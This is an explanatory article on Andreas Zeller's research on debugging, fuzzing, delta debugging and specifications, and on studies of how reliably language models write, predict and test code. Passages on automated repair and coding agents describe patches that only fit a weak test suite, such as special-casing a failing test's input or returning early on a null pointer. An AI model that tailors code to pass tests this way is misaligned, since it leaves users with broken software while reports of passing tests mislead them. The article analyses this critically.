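# Andreas Zeller on the reliability of code written by language models

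## Who is Andreas Zeller, and what does he count as a software error?

Andreas Zeller is a German computer scientist who studies how programs fail and how programmers can find out why. He has been a full professor at Saarland University since 2003 and on the faculty of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken since 2019, according to CISPA. He became known for delta debugging, a 1999 method that automatically narrows a failure down to the circumstances that cause it. He was also among the first to mine version histories, the records of every change to a project's code. In 2005, he, Jacek Śliwerski and Thomas Zimmermann presented the SZZ algorithm, which searches these records for changes that later needed a fix. The algorithm brought him his eleventh impact paper award in July 2026, as Michely (2026) reported in *I have high standards when it comes to coolness*.

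Two of his textbooks are websites where readers can run and change the code for each technique. He wrote The Fuzzing Book, on generating tests, with four co-authors. The Debugging Book followed in 2021, partly because he thinks programmers hardly learn debugging in their training. The European Research Council has awarded him two Advanced Grants, one of up to 2.3 million euros in 2011 and one of 2.5 million in 2023. Both projects address the lack of precise statements of what software should do. *CISPA researcher Andreas Zeller awarded ERC Proof of Concept Grant* (Koltermann, 2025) describes a smaller grant of 150,000 euros for an AI agent that answers questions about software maintenance, so Zeller builds AI tools as well as commenting on them.

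### Errors and surprises

In The Debugging Book's *Introduction to Debugging*, Zeller distinguishes three kinds of error. A bug, or defect, is an error in the code, though programmers also use "bug" loosely for the crash that results. A fault is an error in the program's state, meaning the values it holds in memory while it runs. A failure is an externally visible error in the program's behaviour, such as a crash or a wrong total on an invoice. When the computer executes a defective line, it produces a faulty value; later steps calculate with that value, and at some point the result becomes visible as a failure. Some defects never cause a failure because the conditions that would trigger them do not arise.

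Zeller's chain begins with a mistake, which he defines as a human act or decision. A language model's faulty code doesn't fit this step well, because no person decided on the faulty line. The terms "defect", "fault" and "failure" still mean the same in generated code as in any other code.

All these definitions rest on the word "error", which for Zeller is an unwanted and unintended deviation from what is correct, right or true. In software, the specification states what the program should do, so an error is a deviation from the specification. Zeller said on the podcast SciLux that without a specification, "you have no errors, you only have surprises," as Siemaszko quotes him in *Fuzzing and Testing*.

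For example, in The Fuzzing Book's *Introduction to Software Testing*, a colleague has written a function that computes square roots by successive approximation, and the reader must find out whether it works. A test runs the function on a chosen input and checks the result. The oracle is whatever decides whether the result is right. For the input 4, it can be the known answer, 2. It can also be the rule that the root multiplied by itself must give back the original number, apart from a tiny rounding error. This rule works even for inputs whose roots nobody has looked up, and a computer can apply it to 10,000 random numbers in a fraction of a second. A test suite is a collection of such automated tests, which programmers run again after every change. In *An Overview of Software Testing*, Sumner draws it as a list of pairs, each with an input and an oracle.

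The square root function passes all 10,000 random tests, but it crashes on 0, because it divides by zero, and runs forever on −1. The random numbers started at 1, and even if the range had included 0, it would have come up only about once in a million draws. Testing covers a finite number of inputs and gives no guarantee about the rest.

The crash on 0 is plainly an error, since the square root of 0 is 0 and the function ought to return it. The endless loop on −1 is harder to classify. The defect is in the function if it was supposed to reject negative numbers, but in the calling program if callers were never supposed to pass one. Until somebody decides which rule applies, the loop is only a surprise. The repaired version opens with an assertion, a line that stops the program unless a stated condition holds. Here the condition is that the input must be at least 0, which makes the caller responsible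 for not passing a negative number.

It follows that one can call code wrong only by comparing it with a stated intention, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Knowing who wrote the code may change how much one trusts it, but does not establish what the code was meant to do.

Taken literally, the remark goes too far, because anyone would call a crash an error even though hardly anyone writes down that a program should not crash. Zeller made the same exception when he won his first Advanced Grant. "Programs must not crash – that's easy," he said in idw's *Computer Science Professor Andreas Zeller receives Europe’s most prestigious research award* (2011), before asking what the correct behaviour of banking software or of a plane would be. Some expectations therefore apply to every program without being stated, but they cover only the crudest failures. A bank transfer that runs smoothly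 but charges the wrong fee breaks only a rule about fees, which someone must have stated.

Zeller told idw that a specification precise and complete enough for automatic checking can be as hard to write, and as prone to error, as the program itself. His first grant project, SpecMate, tried to get around this by extracting specifications from existing software. A tool runs a program many times, observes what it does and generalises from the observations. This is valuable for old systems whose specification is lost or never existed, but the result describes what the program does, defects included. It can show that a later version behaves differently, but someone who knows what the software is for must still judge whether the earlier behaviour was right. Twelve years later, according to Theobald in *CISPA Faculty Andreas Zeller receives another ERC Grant*, Zeller described the lack of computer-readable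 specifications as a decades-old obstacle to automated testing, monitoring and debugging.

### Fuzzing and delta debugging

Crashes are the easiest failures to look for automatically because they need no written specification. Fuzzing looks for them by feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. The Fuzzing Book traces the technique to a night in 1988, when Barton Miller, a professor in Wisconsin, was connected to his university's computer by telephone line. A thunderstorm garbled the commands he typed, and they crashed one standard utility after another. Miller then had his students write a program that produces random characters and use it to break as many utilities as they could.

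A basic fuzzer needs only a few lines of code. It fills a string of random length with random characters, passes it to a program and records what happens. When the fuzzer in *The Fuzzing Book*, by Zeller, Gopinath and colleagues, sends 100 random strings to a calculator program, only 9 produce no error message. Nearly all the others are not valid arithmetic, so the calculator rejects them and its deeper functions remain untested. Better fuzzers therefore need some description of what valid inputs look like, an approach also used by Fandango, a test generator from Zeller's group. *The Fuzzing Book* reports that such techniques have found more than 2,600 bugs in the JavaScript interpreters of web browsers.

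When a fuzzer finds a crash, the programmer is left with a long string of nonsense that crashes the program for no visible reason. Delta debugging reduces that string to the part that causes the crash. Suppose a program crashes whenever its input contains the character `<`, but nobody knows this yet, and the fuzzer has found the eight-character input `ab<cd>ef`. Delta debugging cuts the input in half and runs the program on the first half. If the program still crashes, the second half isn't needed to cause the crash, and the search continues in the first.

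| Test | Input | Result | Input kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ab<c` | fails | `ab<c` |
| 2 | `ab` | passes | `ab<c` |
| 3 | `<c` | fails | `<c` |
| 4 | `<` | fails | `<` |

Four tests isolate the cause, and the program never has to run on `d>ef` at all.

This is binary search, and it works as long as one of the two halves fails on its own, but often neither does. The Debugging Book has an example in which a function fails whenever an opening parenthesis comes before a closing one. In a random input of 26 characters, the opening parenthesis is in the first half and the closing one in the second, so both halves pass. Delta debugging then removes one quarter of the input at a time and tests what is left. Whenever the remainder still fails, it discards that quarter. If it can't discard any quarter, it tries eighths, and so on down to single characters. In this case it ends with `()`.

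The general algorithm, which Zeller set out in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, guarantees that the final input is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single remaining character makes the failure disappear. This may not be the smallest possible failing input, since removing two characters at once might still leave one that fails. Finding the minimum with certainty would require testing every combination of characters. An input of eight characters has 254 combinations, and the number roughly doubles with each further character. Guaranteeing only 1-minimality takes far fewer tests, about log₂ *n* in the best case and *n*² + 3*n* in the worst for an input of *n* elements.

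Early trials of delta debugging used real software. In July 1999 the developers of the Mozilla browser had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had yet simplified, and were offering volunteers T-shirts and a place at the launch party for helping. One report concerned a web page that crashed the browser when a user tried to print it. Cleve and Zeller (2000) describe in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* how delta debugging cut that page from 896 lines to one in 57 test runs. It also cut the 95 user actions leading to the crash to 3.

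The method applies to changes in code as well as to inputs. In another trial, a new version of the debugger GDB, which differed from the old one in 178,000 lines, had stopped working properly. Cleve and Zeller divided this difference into 8,721 changes and searched for the one responsible. Most combinations of changes did not produce a program that worked well enough to test. Delta debugging classes such runs as "unresolved", neither pass nor fail, and many of them slow the search. Finding the change took 470 tests. When the researchers grouped the changes by the function they belonged to, the search took 97 tests, or about four hours.

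The method cannot determine what counts as a failure, so someone has to supply an automated test that detects it. This is trivial for a crash, but a test for a wrong account balance must contain the right balance or a rule for calculating it, so a specification is still needed.

### Debugging as experiment

A minimal input shows what triggers a failure, but the programmer must still find the defect. Zeller thinks of this search as a scientific investigation. The programmer forms a hypothesis about the cause, derives a prediction from it, runs the program to test the prediction, and refines or discards the hypothesis.

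His standard example in The Debugging Book is a short function that removes the formatting tags from a web page and keeps the text. Given the word `"foo"` in double quotation marks, it returns the word without them. Only one line of the function handles quotation marks, and it should act only inside a tag, but this input has no tag. Zeller first hypothesizes that the function wrongly records being inside a tag. He adds an assertion that it is outside one, which should stop the program if he is right. The program runs to the end, so the hypothesis is wrong. Next he suspects that the line's condition holds even outside a tag. An assertion placed directly after the condition stops the program, which confirms the suspicion. The condition combines "or" with "and", and Python evaluates "and" first, so a double quotation mark satisfies the condition anywhere until parentheses are added to correct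 the grouping.

Before anyone changes the code, Zeller requires a diagnosis that explains both how the defect led to the failure and why the code is incorrect. A patch can make a failure go away without meeting the second condition. His deliberately bad example is a line that checks for the exact input of the failing test and returns the expected answer. The test then passes, but the function is still wrong for every other input of the same kind.

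For larger programs, the hypotheses usually concern where a wrong value came from. In the interview Sudbery and Zeller published as *The Debugging Book* (2025), Zeller describes the search as a walk backwards. The programmer starts from the wrong result, looks up the values that went into it, finds one that is already wrong, and repeats this until they reach the step that contains the defect, where all the inputs are correct but the output is wrong. Working backwards is awkward because programs run forwards, but tools can record the origin of every value during the run, which slows the program down. It is harder to tell whether an intermediate value is correct, because specifications, where they exist, mostly cover a program's inputs and outputs rather than the steps between.

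Zeller emphasizes running the program because of how he defines a cause. Cleve and Zeller define it as an event without which the effect would not have occurred. To show that something caused a failure, one has to remove it and see whether the failure disappears. Studying the code can rule out lines that had no influence on the result, but only another run can show that a line caused the failure. In the 2025 interview he went further and argued that one cannot understand a program's behavior merely by examining its code. This is too strong as a general rule. He grants in the same conversation that many people spot bugs just by reasoning about a program, and for simple functions with well-understood mathematics, a proof can establish correctness without any run. The claim is more convincing for large programs that depend on other people's code, which the programmer may be unable to read.

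His criticism of language models is based on this distinction between reading a program and running it. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and code, and produces new text or code from a prompt. On its own, it writes a program without executing it. A coding agent is an LLM that can also run programs, read the results and revise its code over many steps, so it can carry out experiments of the kind Zeller describes if it has an oracle to judge their outcome. In vibe coding, a person builds software by prompting an LLM and reads little or none of the resulting code. The person may notice that the program does something odd, but has no diagnosis and often no specification beyond the prompt.

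## What does Zeller say goes wrong when a language model writes code?

Zeller's criticism starts from an experience he described to Sudbery in the July 2025 interview. Two days earlier, he had needed to rewrite about 200 lines of Python in C++ without changing what they did. He hadn't programmed in C++ for some 15 years, so he asked GPT, OpenAI's language model, to do it. GPT produced the new code within a second, and it compiled but did not work properly. Zeller spent hours debugging it, which he estimated was longer than writing it himself would have taken.

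The code compiled, but that is little evidence that it was right. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but it can't check whether the program calculates what somebody wanted. Zeller did not say what was wrong with his port, but differences between Python and C++ can cause this kind of error. When Python divides −7 by 2 as whole numbers, it rounds down and gives −4. C++ drops the fraction and gives −3. A line-by-line translation of such a division compiles and gives wrong results only for some negative numbers.

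Zeller himself called the story anecdotal. It concerns one task and one model, whose version he did not name, and the comparison relies on a guess about how fast he would have been in a language he had not used for 15 years. In his account, the model never ran its own code; he ran and debugged it himself. Letting the model run the code could have helped a great deal with a port, because the old program's output can be used to check the new one's. A tool can feed the same random inputs to both versions and report every difference.

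### Familiar errors

Zeller thinks language models are very good at spotting the errors that everybody makes, because other programmers have already fixed them elsewhere and tutorials discuss them. He doubts that the models understand what is going on in a particular program. A loop that stops one step too early is a common error. But if one part of an invoicing program stores prices in cents and another reads them as euros, every line may look ordinary, and only someone who knows how the two parts fit together can see the defect.

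If a model recognises errors by their resemblance to code it was trained on, then changing how a program looks but not what it does, for example by renaming a variable, should make the model worse at finding errors. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, presented in May 2026, describes a test of this. The researchers took faults that a model had located correctly and altered the code without changing its behaviour. In 78% of cases, the model then failed to locate the same fault. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning depends partly on features of the code unrelated to its meaning.

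*CoRE* (2026), a benchmark that its developers ran on eight leading models, offers similar evidence. The models' performance varied significantly between equivalent programs, such as one that adds up a list in a loop and one that calls a built-in function to do it.

Both results support Zeller's suspicion that the familiar look of code influences a model more than it should. They support his contrast between common and particular errors only indirectly, because they concern how the code was written, not how common the errors were.

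### Predicting a run instead of making one

Zeller's more ambitious claim is about running programs. He told Sudbery that a debugger reveals "knowledge you can only have if you really execute the program". Researchers can test this by giving a model a program and an input, asking it for the output, and comparing its answer with the output of a real run.

Zeller has since helped to carry out such a test. CISPA lists him as a co-author of *Can LLMs Really Reason about Code?*, a conference paper dated 5 July 2026. The researchers gave models any two of a program's code, input and output, and asked for the third. With a function that reverses words, for instance, a model might have to predict `pots` from the code and `stop`, recover `stop` from the code and `pots`, or write the function from the two words. Recovering inputs is useful in debugging, where a programmer often has a bad result and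 wants to know what could have produced it.

The paper's four datasets cover string processing, array operations and coding challenges in JavaScript and Python, and the researchers made some of the code more complex. Closed-weight models, whose trained parameters are not public, did best on every dataset. On string tasks where the same input always gives the same output, they recovered every input. Performance on predicting outputs was comparatively stable across the tasks. Writing the code was the hardest task, and smaller models often failed at it. This is probably in part because several functions can fit the same input and output. An input of 4 and an output of 2 fit a function that takes the square root, halves its input or subtracts 2.

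The researchers also found that what a model learns about one codebase can carry over to another, especially for predicting inputs. How well it carries over depends heavily on the model's capacity and on how they fine-tuned it (trained it further for the task).

These findings conflict with a strict reading of what Zeller said in 2025. A model that recovers every input to a string function has inferred something about the function's behaviour from the code and the output, without a debugger.

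Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) also found high scores, with accuracy ranging from 85% to 98%. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, they tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. They used 427 pieces of code with 12 inputs each. Some inputs were ordinary, some were extreme but allowed, such as an empty string, and others were invalid, such as text where the program expects a number. For invalid inputs, the model had to recognise that the program would reject them.

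The wrong answers fell into nine categories, including faulty arithmetic, wrong positions in a list and skipped statements. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet misjudged what Python's `split` function, which cuts a string into pieces, would return. The researchers corrected 58% of the arithmetic errors by using a tool to supply reliable intermediate results. This gives Zeller some support, since the models did better once a tool had done the calculation.

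An accuracy of 98% per prediction also leaves a large chance of error in debugging, because tracing a wrong value back to its origin takes many steps. If a search needs 20 correct predictions in a row, and each is right 98% of the time independently of the others, the whole chain is right about 67% of the time. At 85% per step, the figure is about 4%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and a model can check its work.

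A correct prediction also may not always reflect an understanding of the program. According to *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), the leading models predict outputs on published benchmarks with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers then changed the inputs slightly while keeping their type, so a list of numbers stayed a list of numbers. A model should be right about all these neighbouring inputs if it understood the program and wrong about all of them if it misread it, but the models frequently got some right and others wrong.

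*CoRE* reports a related problem, "superficial execution", in which models gave the right final output without correctly working out the program's intermediate states. This matters particularly for debugging, where the programmer is looking for a wrong intermediate value.

The high scores are partly due to the test programs. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, collected 1,200 problems from earlier benchmarks and popular Python projects. They rated each on nine measures of complexity, such as how deeply its loops and conditions are nested and how often it calls other people's code. All the programs from earlier studies of code reasoning fell into the lower-complexity group. They then tested ten models on 500 of the problems and compared the results for the lower- and higher-complexity groups.

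| What the model had to predict | Average drop from lower to higher complexity |
|---|---|
| The input, given the output | 37.36% |
| The output, given the input | 36.16% |
| The values of variables in loops | 20.90% |
| Which branches the program takes | 48.60% |

One of the harder problems is a function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. It calls another function to get the scores, then passes them to a function from an outside library. To predict the result, a model must follow the values through all three functions. Liu and colleagues found that the problems models got wrong had longer chains of calls, and that nested loops and conditions caused the most trouble. Zeller recommends a debugger for a similar situation.

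The models in the two 2025 studies are well over a year old, and current ones would presumably score higher. Still, the decline on complex code suggests that results from short programs may not hold for more complex ones.

Together, the studies show that the word "only" in Zeller's claim is wrong, because models can often work out what a program will do by examining it. But their predictions are least reliable on the large, interconnected programs where debugging is hardest, while running a program shows what it actually does. Under Zeller's own debugging method, a model's prediction is a hypothesis that still has to be tested by experiment.

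### Large rewrites

Zeller's remaining objection is to the size of the changes. When Sudbery asked whether code would still be readable after an automatic repair, Zeller replied that older repair tools add a line or two, or correct a calculation that is off by one. A language model, he said, might propose replacing 100 lines with 200 others that it has "just hallucinated", or made up.

He did not explain in detail why size matters, but his rule that a diagnosis must come before a fix suggests a reason. If changing one line makes a failure disappear, that line had something to do with it, but if a model replaces 100 lines with 200 new ones, the cause could be anywhere in the old lines, and the new ones may contain defects of their own. Delta debugging could in principle find which parts of the rewrite made the difference, as it did for GDB, provided that enough of the versions mixing old and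 new code ran well enough to test.

Zeller gave no figures on how often models propose such rewrites. His objection to them is weaker than the other two in one respect, because a user can ask for the smallest possible change and reject anything larger, whereas no instruction can give a model knowledge of a run that never took place. A small change is also not necessarily a good one. Zeller's own example of a bad patch, which checks for the exact input of a failing test, is very short.

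A large amount of new code can also hide defects that cause no visible failure. Security weaknesses often go unnoticed because the program behaves normally until somebody attacks it. Zeller complained to Sudbery about code that plainly didn't work; he did not raise security weaknesses.

Other researchers tested five models directly for such weaknesses in *Q AEval Benchmarking Secure Coding Ability of LLMs on Real World Tasks* (2026). They asked the models more than 10,000 security-related questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Three scanners, which examine code without running it, identified vulnerabilities in the Java and Python code that the models wrote. Because people write insecure code too, the researchers used the website's own questions and answers as a human baseline. Scanners mostly look for known patterns, so they can raise false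 alarms and can miss a weakness specific to one program.

### What would have satisfied him

Zeller also told Sudbery that, for his port, he would have liked to give the model his 200 lines of code together with the 20,000 around them. The model would then have run, tested and debugged its translation before returning it "a few hours later". He would have been very happy with that, but said "we're not there yet" and expected debugging to remain a manual activity for the time being.

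Coding agents now work in much this way, and they can also search a large project for the files they need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, most of which involve software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, four months before the interview came out, and it has grown quickly since.

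Zeller was therefore right about the models of 2025, which usually could not finish a job that would have taken a skilled person several hours. Such jobs are now well within models' range, and his "not there yet" no longer holds for work like his port, whose result an agent can check against the Python original.

His wish is not fully met for some kinds of programming. A time horizon is the task length at which a model still fails half the time, so somebody has to check whether a given result is correct. A model given 20,000 lines of context may also not use them all equally well. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* found that models reasoned noticeably better about code that came earlier in the context. METR also measures the horizon mostly on tasks that a computer can score automatically. An agent that writes a new program, with no older version to compare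 it with, can run the program repeatedly but has no oracle to check the output against.

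## Why would generated code still need tests and specifications?

Programmers usually fill this gap with a test suite. Zeller discussed how far they can rely on it when Sudbery asked him about automated repair, in which a computer searches for a code change that removes a failure.

A repair tool needs a test suite in which at least one test fails. It first finds the lines that could have contributed to the failure, for instance by tracing where a wrong value came from. Then it makes random changes to those lines and runs the suite after each one. A change is a possible repair if fewer tests fail and every test that passed before still passes. Zeller told Sudbery that repair was still mostly a research topic in 2025, though companies such as Facebook already used it.

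Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but the programmer wrote `total > 100`, so an order of exactly 100 euros gets none. The suite has three tests, and the tool tries four changes.

| Condition | 50 euros: no discount | 100 euros: discount | 150 euros: discount | Possible repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total > 100` (original) | passes | fails | passes | |
| `total < 100` | fails | fails | fails | no |
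| `total == 100` | passes | passes | fails | no |
| `total > 99` | passes | passes | passes | yes |
| `total >= 100` | passes | passes | passes | yes |

The condition `total > 99` is wrong because it gives a discount on an order of 99.50 euros. The tool can't distinguish it from the correct repair, since no test uses an amount between 99 and 100. Without the test for 150 euros, `total == 100` would also have passed the tests, and every order above 100 euros would have lost its discount.

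Zeller warned that with a weak test suite, repairs are likely to fix symptoms rather than causes. He gave the example of a null pointer. A pointer tells a program where in memory to find a piece of data. A null pointer doesn't point to any data, so a program that tries to follow one usually crashes. Many automatic repairs, he said, just make the function return early if the pointer is null, which prevents the crash but also skips the rest of the function. If the function emails receipts, and the pointer is null for customers without an account, those customers never get a receipt. This repair would pass a test suite that checks only for crashes, but fail a test that checks whether the receipt was sent.

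Zeller said this only about repair tools, but the reasoning seems to apply to any code that people accept because it passes tests. A coding agent that revises a program until the suite passes is also searching for code that fits the tests, though its guesses are far better than random ones. Asked for a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, a current model will almost certainly write `>= 100`. It gets this condition from the prompt and its training, and the three tests provide no evidence about an order of 99.50 euros. When the intended behaviour is unusual and the prompt omits it, the agent depends on the tests as much as the repair tool does.

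### Checking answers as well as crashes

Writing a separate test for every case is slow. Zeller's group instead describes valid behaviour once and has a computer generate the tests from the description. Its test generator, Fandango, combines a grammar, which is a set of rules for building a message out of parts, with constraints that the parts must satisfy. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller, 2025) extended Fandango to protocols, the rules by which programs exchange messages. Its grammars label each message with the party that sends it.

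Take a simple server that must send back whatever text it receives. Its grammar could look like this:

```
<exchange> ::= <client:request> <server:response>
<request>  ::= <length> <payload>
<response> ::= <length> <payload>
```

One constraint requires the length field in each message to equal the number of characters in the payload, which is the text itself. Another requires the response to repeat the request's payload. The grammar alone can't express either constraint.

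Fandango might generate the request `3abc`, send it, and use the grammar to split the server's answer into length and payload. Suppose the server answers `3abd`. The answer has the right form and a correct length, and nothing has crashed, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss the error. Fandango compares "abd" with "abc" and reports a failure. The constraints thus help generate valid inputs and also serve as an oracle for the answers.

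Real protocols contain similar rules. In the email protocol SMTP, the client opens by giving its host name, and in Liggesmeyer and his co-authors' example, the server's greeting must repeat that name. Other constraints can require a checksum to match its message or rule out error messages during an exchange. The researchers found that Fandango could reach more code and find more bugs than AFLNET, a fuzzer that alters recorded exchanges.

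The constraints catch only the errors that somebody thought to rule out. If nobody had required the server to repeat the payload, `3abd` would have passed. Specifications also take time to write. For one study, a protocol expert needed 3.5 hours to specify POP3, a simple protocol for fetching email, and 14 hours for the more complex IMAP.

### Having a language model write the specification

*Synthesizing Precise Protocol Specs from Natural Language for Effective Test Generation* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to use a language model to turn written requirements into tests. Zeller wrote it with another CISPA researcher and two from Volkswagen, where engineers do this work by hand. When the researchers had asked language models for tests directly, the models invented inputs, missed corner cases and produced tests that were hard to trace back to a requirement.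 Their tool, AutoSpec, instead has the model write a specification for the test generator Fandango. People can compare this specification with the original text and correct it, and Fandango can then generate any number of tests without the model.

AutoSpec starts from a protocol's official standard, which is mostly English prose. The model extracts the messages, their permitted order and the conditions on them, then turns these into a grammar. Fandango uses the grammar to test an existing server. If the server rejects a message or answers unexpectedly, the model receives the error and corrects the grammar, for up to seven rounds.

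The researchers tried this on five internet protocols and compared the results with the expert's specifications. On average, AutoSpec recovered 92.8% of the message types that clients send and 80.2% of those that servers send. The servers accepted 81.5% of the commands it generated. The standards were essential, since in 15 attempts to specify POP3 without its standard, the model never produced a grammar that Fandango could use.

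AutoSpec did much worse on constraints. It found an average of 16.7% of the conditions on single fields, all of them in POP3, and none of the conditions that relate one field to another. The researchers explain that the standards often list the client's commands explicitly but scatter these conditions through the prose. For the server that repeats its input, a specification with this weakness would describe both messages correctly but omit the rule that their payloads must match, so `3abd` would pass. The high percentages therefore show that AutoSpec can exchange valid messages with a server, but they are much weaker evidence that it can tell whether the server's answers are correct. The experiments used a GPT-4-class model, so a current one would probably find more constraints.

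Correcting a specification against an existing server is also risky, because the model may change a correct rule to match a defect in the server. AutoSpec limits this risk by linking each rule to the passage it came from and checking corrections against the text. The researchers concede that some of these errors may remain, especially where several servers share the same mistake.

Zeller's more recent proposal gives people a larger role. He describes "personalized fuzzing", in which testers put their own knowledge and that of LLMs into Fandango, in the abstract for a September 2026 talk at GOTO Copenhagen, on Gotopia's *Andreas Zeller* page. A tester could, for example, require a voltage to follow a bell curve but never exceed 20 millivolts. AutoSpec's results suggest that it would be sensible for the model to draft the message formats and for a tester who knows the product to add the rules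 for a correct answer.

### Learning from the program's behaviour

Many programs have no standard to translate, so Zeller's group has also trained models on what programs do when they run. *Learning Program Behavioral Models from Synthesized Input-Output Pairs* (Mammadov, Klakow and colleagues, 2024) introduced Modelizer, which trains a small neural network to imitate a single program. Modelizer uses a grammar to generate inputs, runs the program on them and records the outputs. The network then learns to turn inputs into outputs, much as a translation system learns to turn German sentences into English ones.

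One of their test programs was Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. Given text in Markdown, a simple formatting notation, the network predicts the web page that Pandoc would produce. Pandoc mostly changes the formatting and not the words, so the researchers replaced the words with placeholders to focus the network's training on structure. A network can also learn to predict an input from an output, such as an input that might trigger a given error message.

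Modelizer's networks are tiny compared with LLMs, with fewer than 6.3 million parameters for formats such as Markdown, and they reached up to 95.4% accuracy. But the computation they need grows with the square of the length of the data, and such networks tend to make mistakes on long sequences. Developers must also do some of the configuration by hand.

PROSA, the project behind Zeller's 2025 grant, is meant to test whether the approach works for a large program. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the goal is an agent that learns one program's behaviour and then answers questions such as which configuration will turn a button green. Zeller told Koltermann that the earlier research had covered only small examples, and that the key question was whether the methods would scale. He expected the training to take a lot of computing power but to cost far less than having a person learn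 the program.

He also said that his group's models take a program's entire behaviour into account, while a model like ChatGPT "can only view code in isolation". This overstates the difference, because a network like Modelizer's learns only from the runs in its training data, and a coding agent can run the program too.

Such a model reproduces the program's defects, as did the specifications that Zeller's earlier project SpecMate extracted from existing software. If it were trained on the shop's faulty code, it would predict that an order of 100 euros gets no discount.

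In *The power of experimentation*, a keynote he gave on 22 May, Zeller (2026) developed the idea into a forecast. According to the abstract, most coding assistants are "observation-only", meaning they learn common patterns from existing code and adapt them to a new context. But the supply of code to learn from is limited, and LLMs have not excelled at predicting from code what will happen when it runs. Zeller argues that future systems will experiment on a massive scale, varying a program's inputs and its code to learn how it behaves. They could then predict the effect of a change or suggest how to achieve a desired one. He thinks people may see such systems as "super coders", in contrast to current AI coders, and that they may become far more competent than the most experienced programmers.

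Experiments offer a way around a shortage of code, because a single program can supply new pairs of inputs and outputs as long as there is computing power to run it. The description "observation-only" fits a model that writes code in one go, but it is less convincing for coding agents, which already run programs and learn from the results while they work on a task. Zeller's proposal goes further, because his systems would keep accumulating knowledge about a program and its environment. The proposal is still a forecast, and the published results from Modelizer are for much smaller problems.

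Zeller gives the example of asking such a system whether any input bypasses a program's authorization, and if so, which. If the system finds such an input, anybody can confirm it by running the program, but one may still exist even if the system finds none. The system also needs information about who is allowed to do what. An administrator who opens another user's file may be doing their job or exploiting a defect, and the program's behaviour alone doesn't show which.

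### Could a model write its own tests?

A language model can write the tests and the specification as well as the code, but it may repeat its mistakes in them. If the program is based on a wrong reading of the request, the tests may be based on the same wrong reading, and the program will pass them.

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) examined how much a specification helps a model write tests. They had models write small functions from short descriptions that left out some special cases. One function, `clamp`, forces a number into a range, and its full specification requires an error if the lower limit is above the upper one.

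Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code. In the main comparison, it received the description with either an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases or the specification as a list of rules, and the number of tests was the same in both cases. When tests failed, Sonnet also repaired the code, whichever model had written it, and the researchers checked the result with their own hidden test suite. On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 original programs were faulty.

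| What the test writer received | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0 |
| Description only, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Description and an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 |
| Description and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| Description and specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| Description and specification as a list of rules | 30 |

The content of the specification mattered much more than the number of tests or how the model planned them. With the rules, every program was correct after repair, but with the instruction to test edge cases, 62% were correct, even after an extra round of repair. This gap of 38 percentage points was the same for all three Claude models that wrote the code. When OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did all the work themselves, on a slightly larger set of tasks, the gaps were 28 and 19 points.

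Tests written without the rules also rejected correct code, in 33% of checks on three other functions, while tests based on the rules never did. One function turns a positive number into the name of a spreadsheet column. The test writer repeatedly tried 0 and assumed it should cause an error, although the specification did not cover 0 and the reference solution returned an empty string. A model that changes correct code to pass such a test makes the code worse.

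The researchers also tested the danger of repeated mistakes more directly, using 24 faulty programs. Without the rules, the test writer caught 7 of them when it could not see the code and none when it could, because it then wrote tests that matched the faulty behaviour. With the rules, it caught all 24 either way. An agent that writes a program and then derives its tests from the finished code also risks writing tests that match the code's faults.

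Next, Haeri and Ghelichi had Sonnet write the rules itself from the descriptions alone. Tests based on these rules caught only 47% of the faulty programs. For `clamp`, the model wrote a rule for equal limits but none for reversed ones. When the prompt asked for errors and boundary cases, the tests caught every faulty program but wrongly rejected 33% of the correct ones. One invented rule required a function to reject lowercase Roman numerals. The researchers calculated that a person would have had to add or correct only five rules across the eight tasks.

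Other results count against a large general effect. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment through a different programming interface, Sonnet caught all 30 faulty programs without any rules, up from 18 before. The rules could not improve on that, although they still raised the share that Claude Opus 4.8 caught from 50% to 100%. On HumanEval+, a public benchmark with well-specified tasks, only 22 of 360 programs were faulty. Tests with the rules caught 13 of them, compared with 14 without. The rules therefore seem to help mainly with behaviour that the original description leaves out.

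If the description of `clamp` does not mention reversed limits, a function that accepts them and returns a number without reporting an error is, in Zeller's terms, only a surprise. The test writer with the rules had an advantage partly because the rules contained the researchers' decisions. This makes the comparison less informative about how well models test, but software developers normally face the same situation, since a customer or employer has made decisions that the request does not mention. A stronger model may guess the usual convention more often, but if an error and a quiet correction are both reasonable, it has to ask which one the customer wants.

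## How does he see the work of programmers, testers and researchers changing?

In July 2025, Zeller expected language models to give programmers more debugging to do. When Sudbery and Zeller discussed how developers spend their time, he said that about half of software development goes into debugging, and that vibe coding with LLMs would raise the share. (The transcript prints "LLM-driven" as "Elm-driven".)

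He did not say where the figure came from. In *AI accelerates code, but delays tests*, a March 2026 report for the German technology site heise, Weiss puts testing, debugging and verification together at about half of development time, which would leave less than half for debugging alone. Both figures are rough, and testing is hard to separate from debugging.

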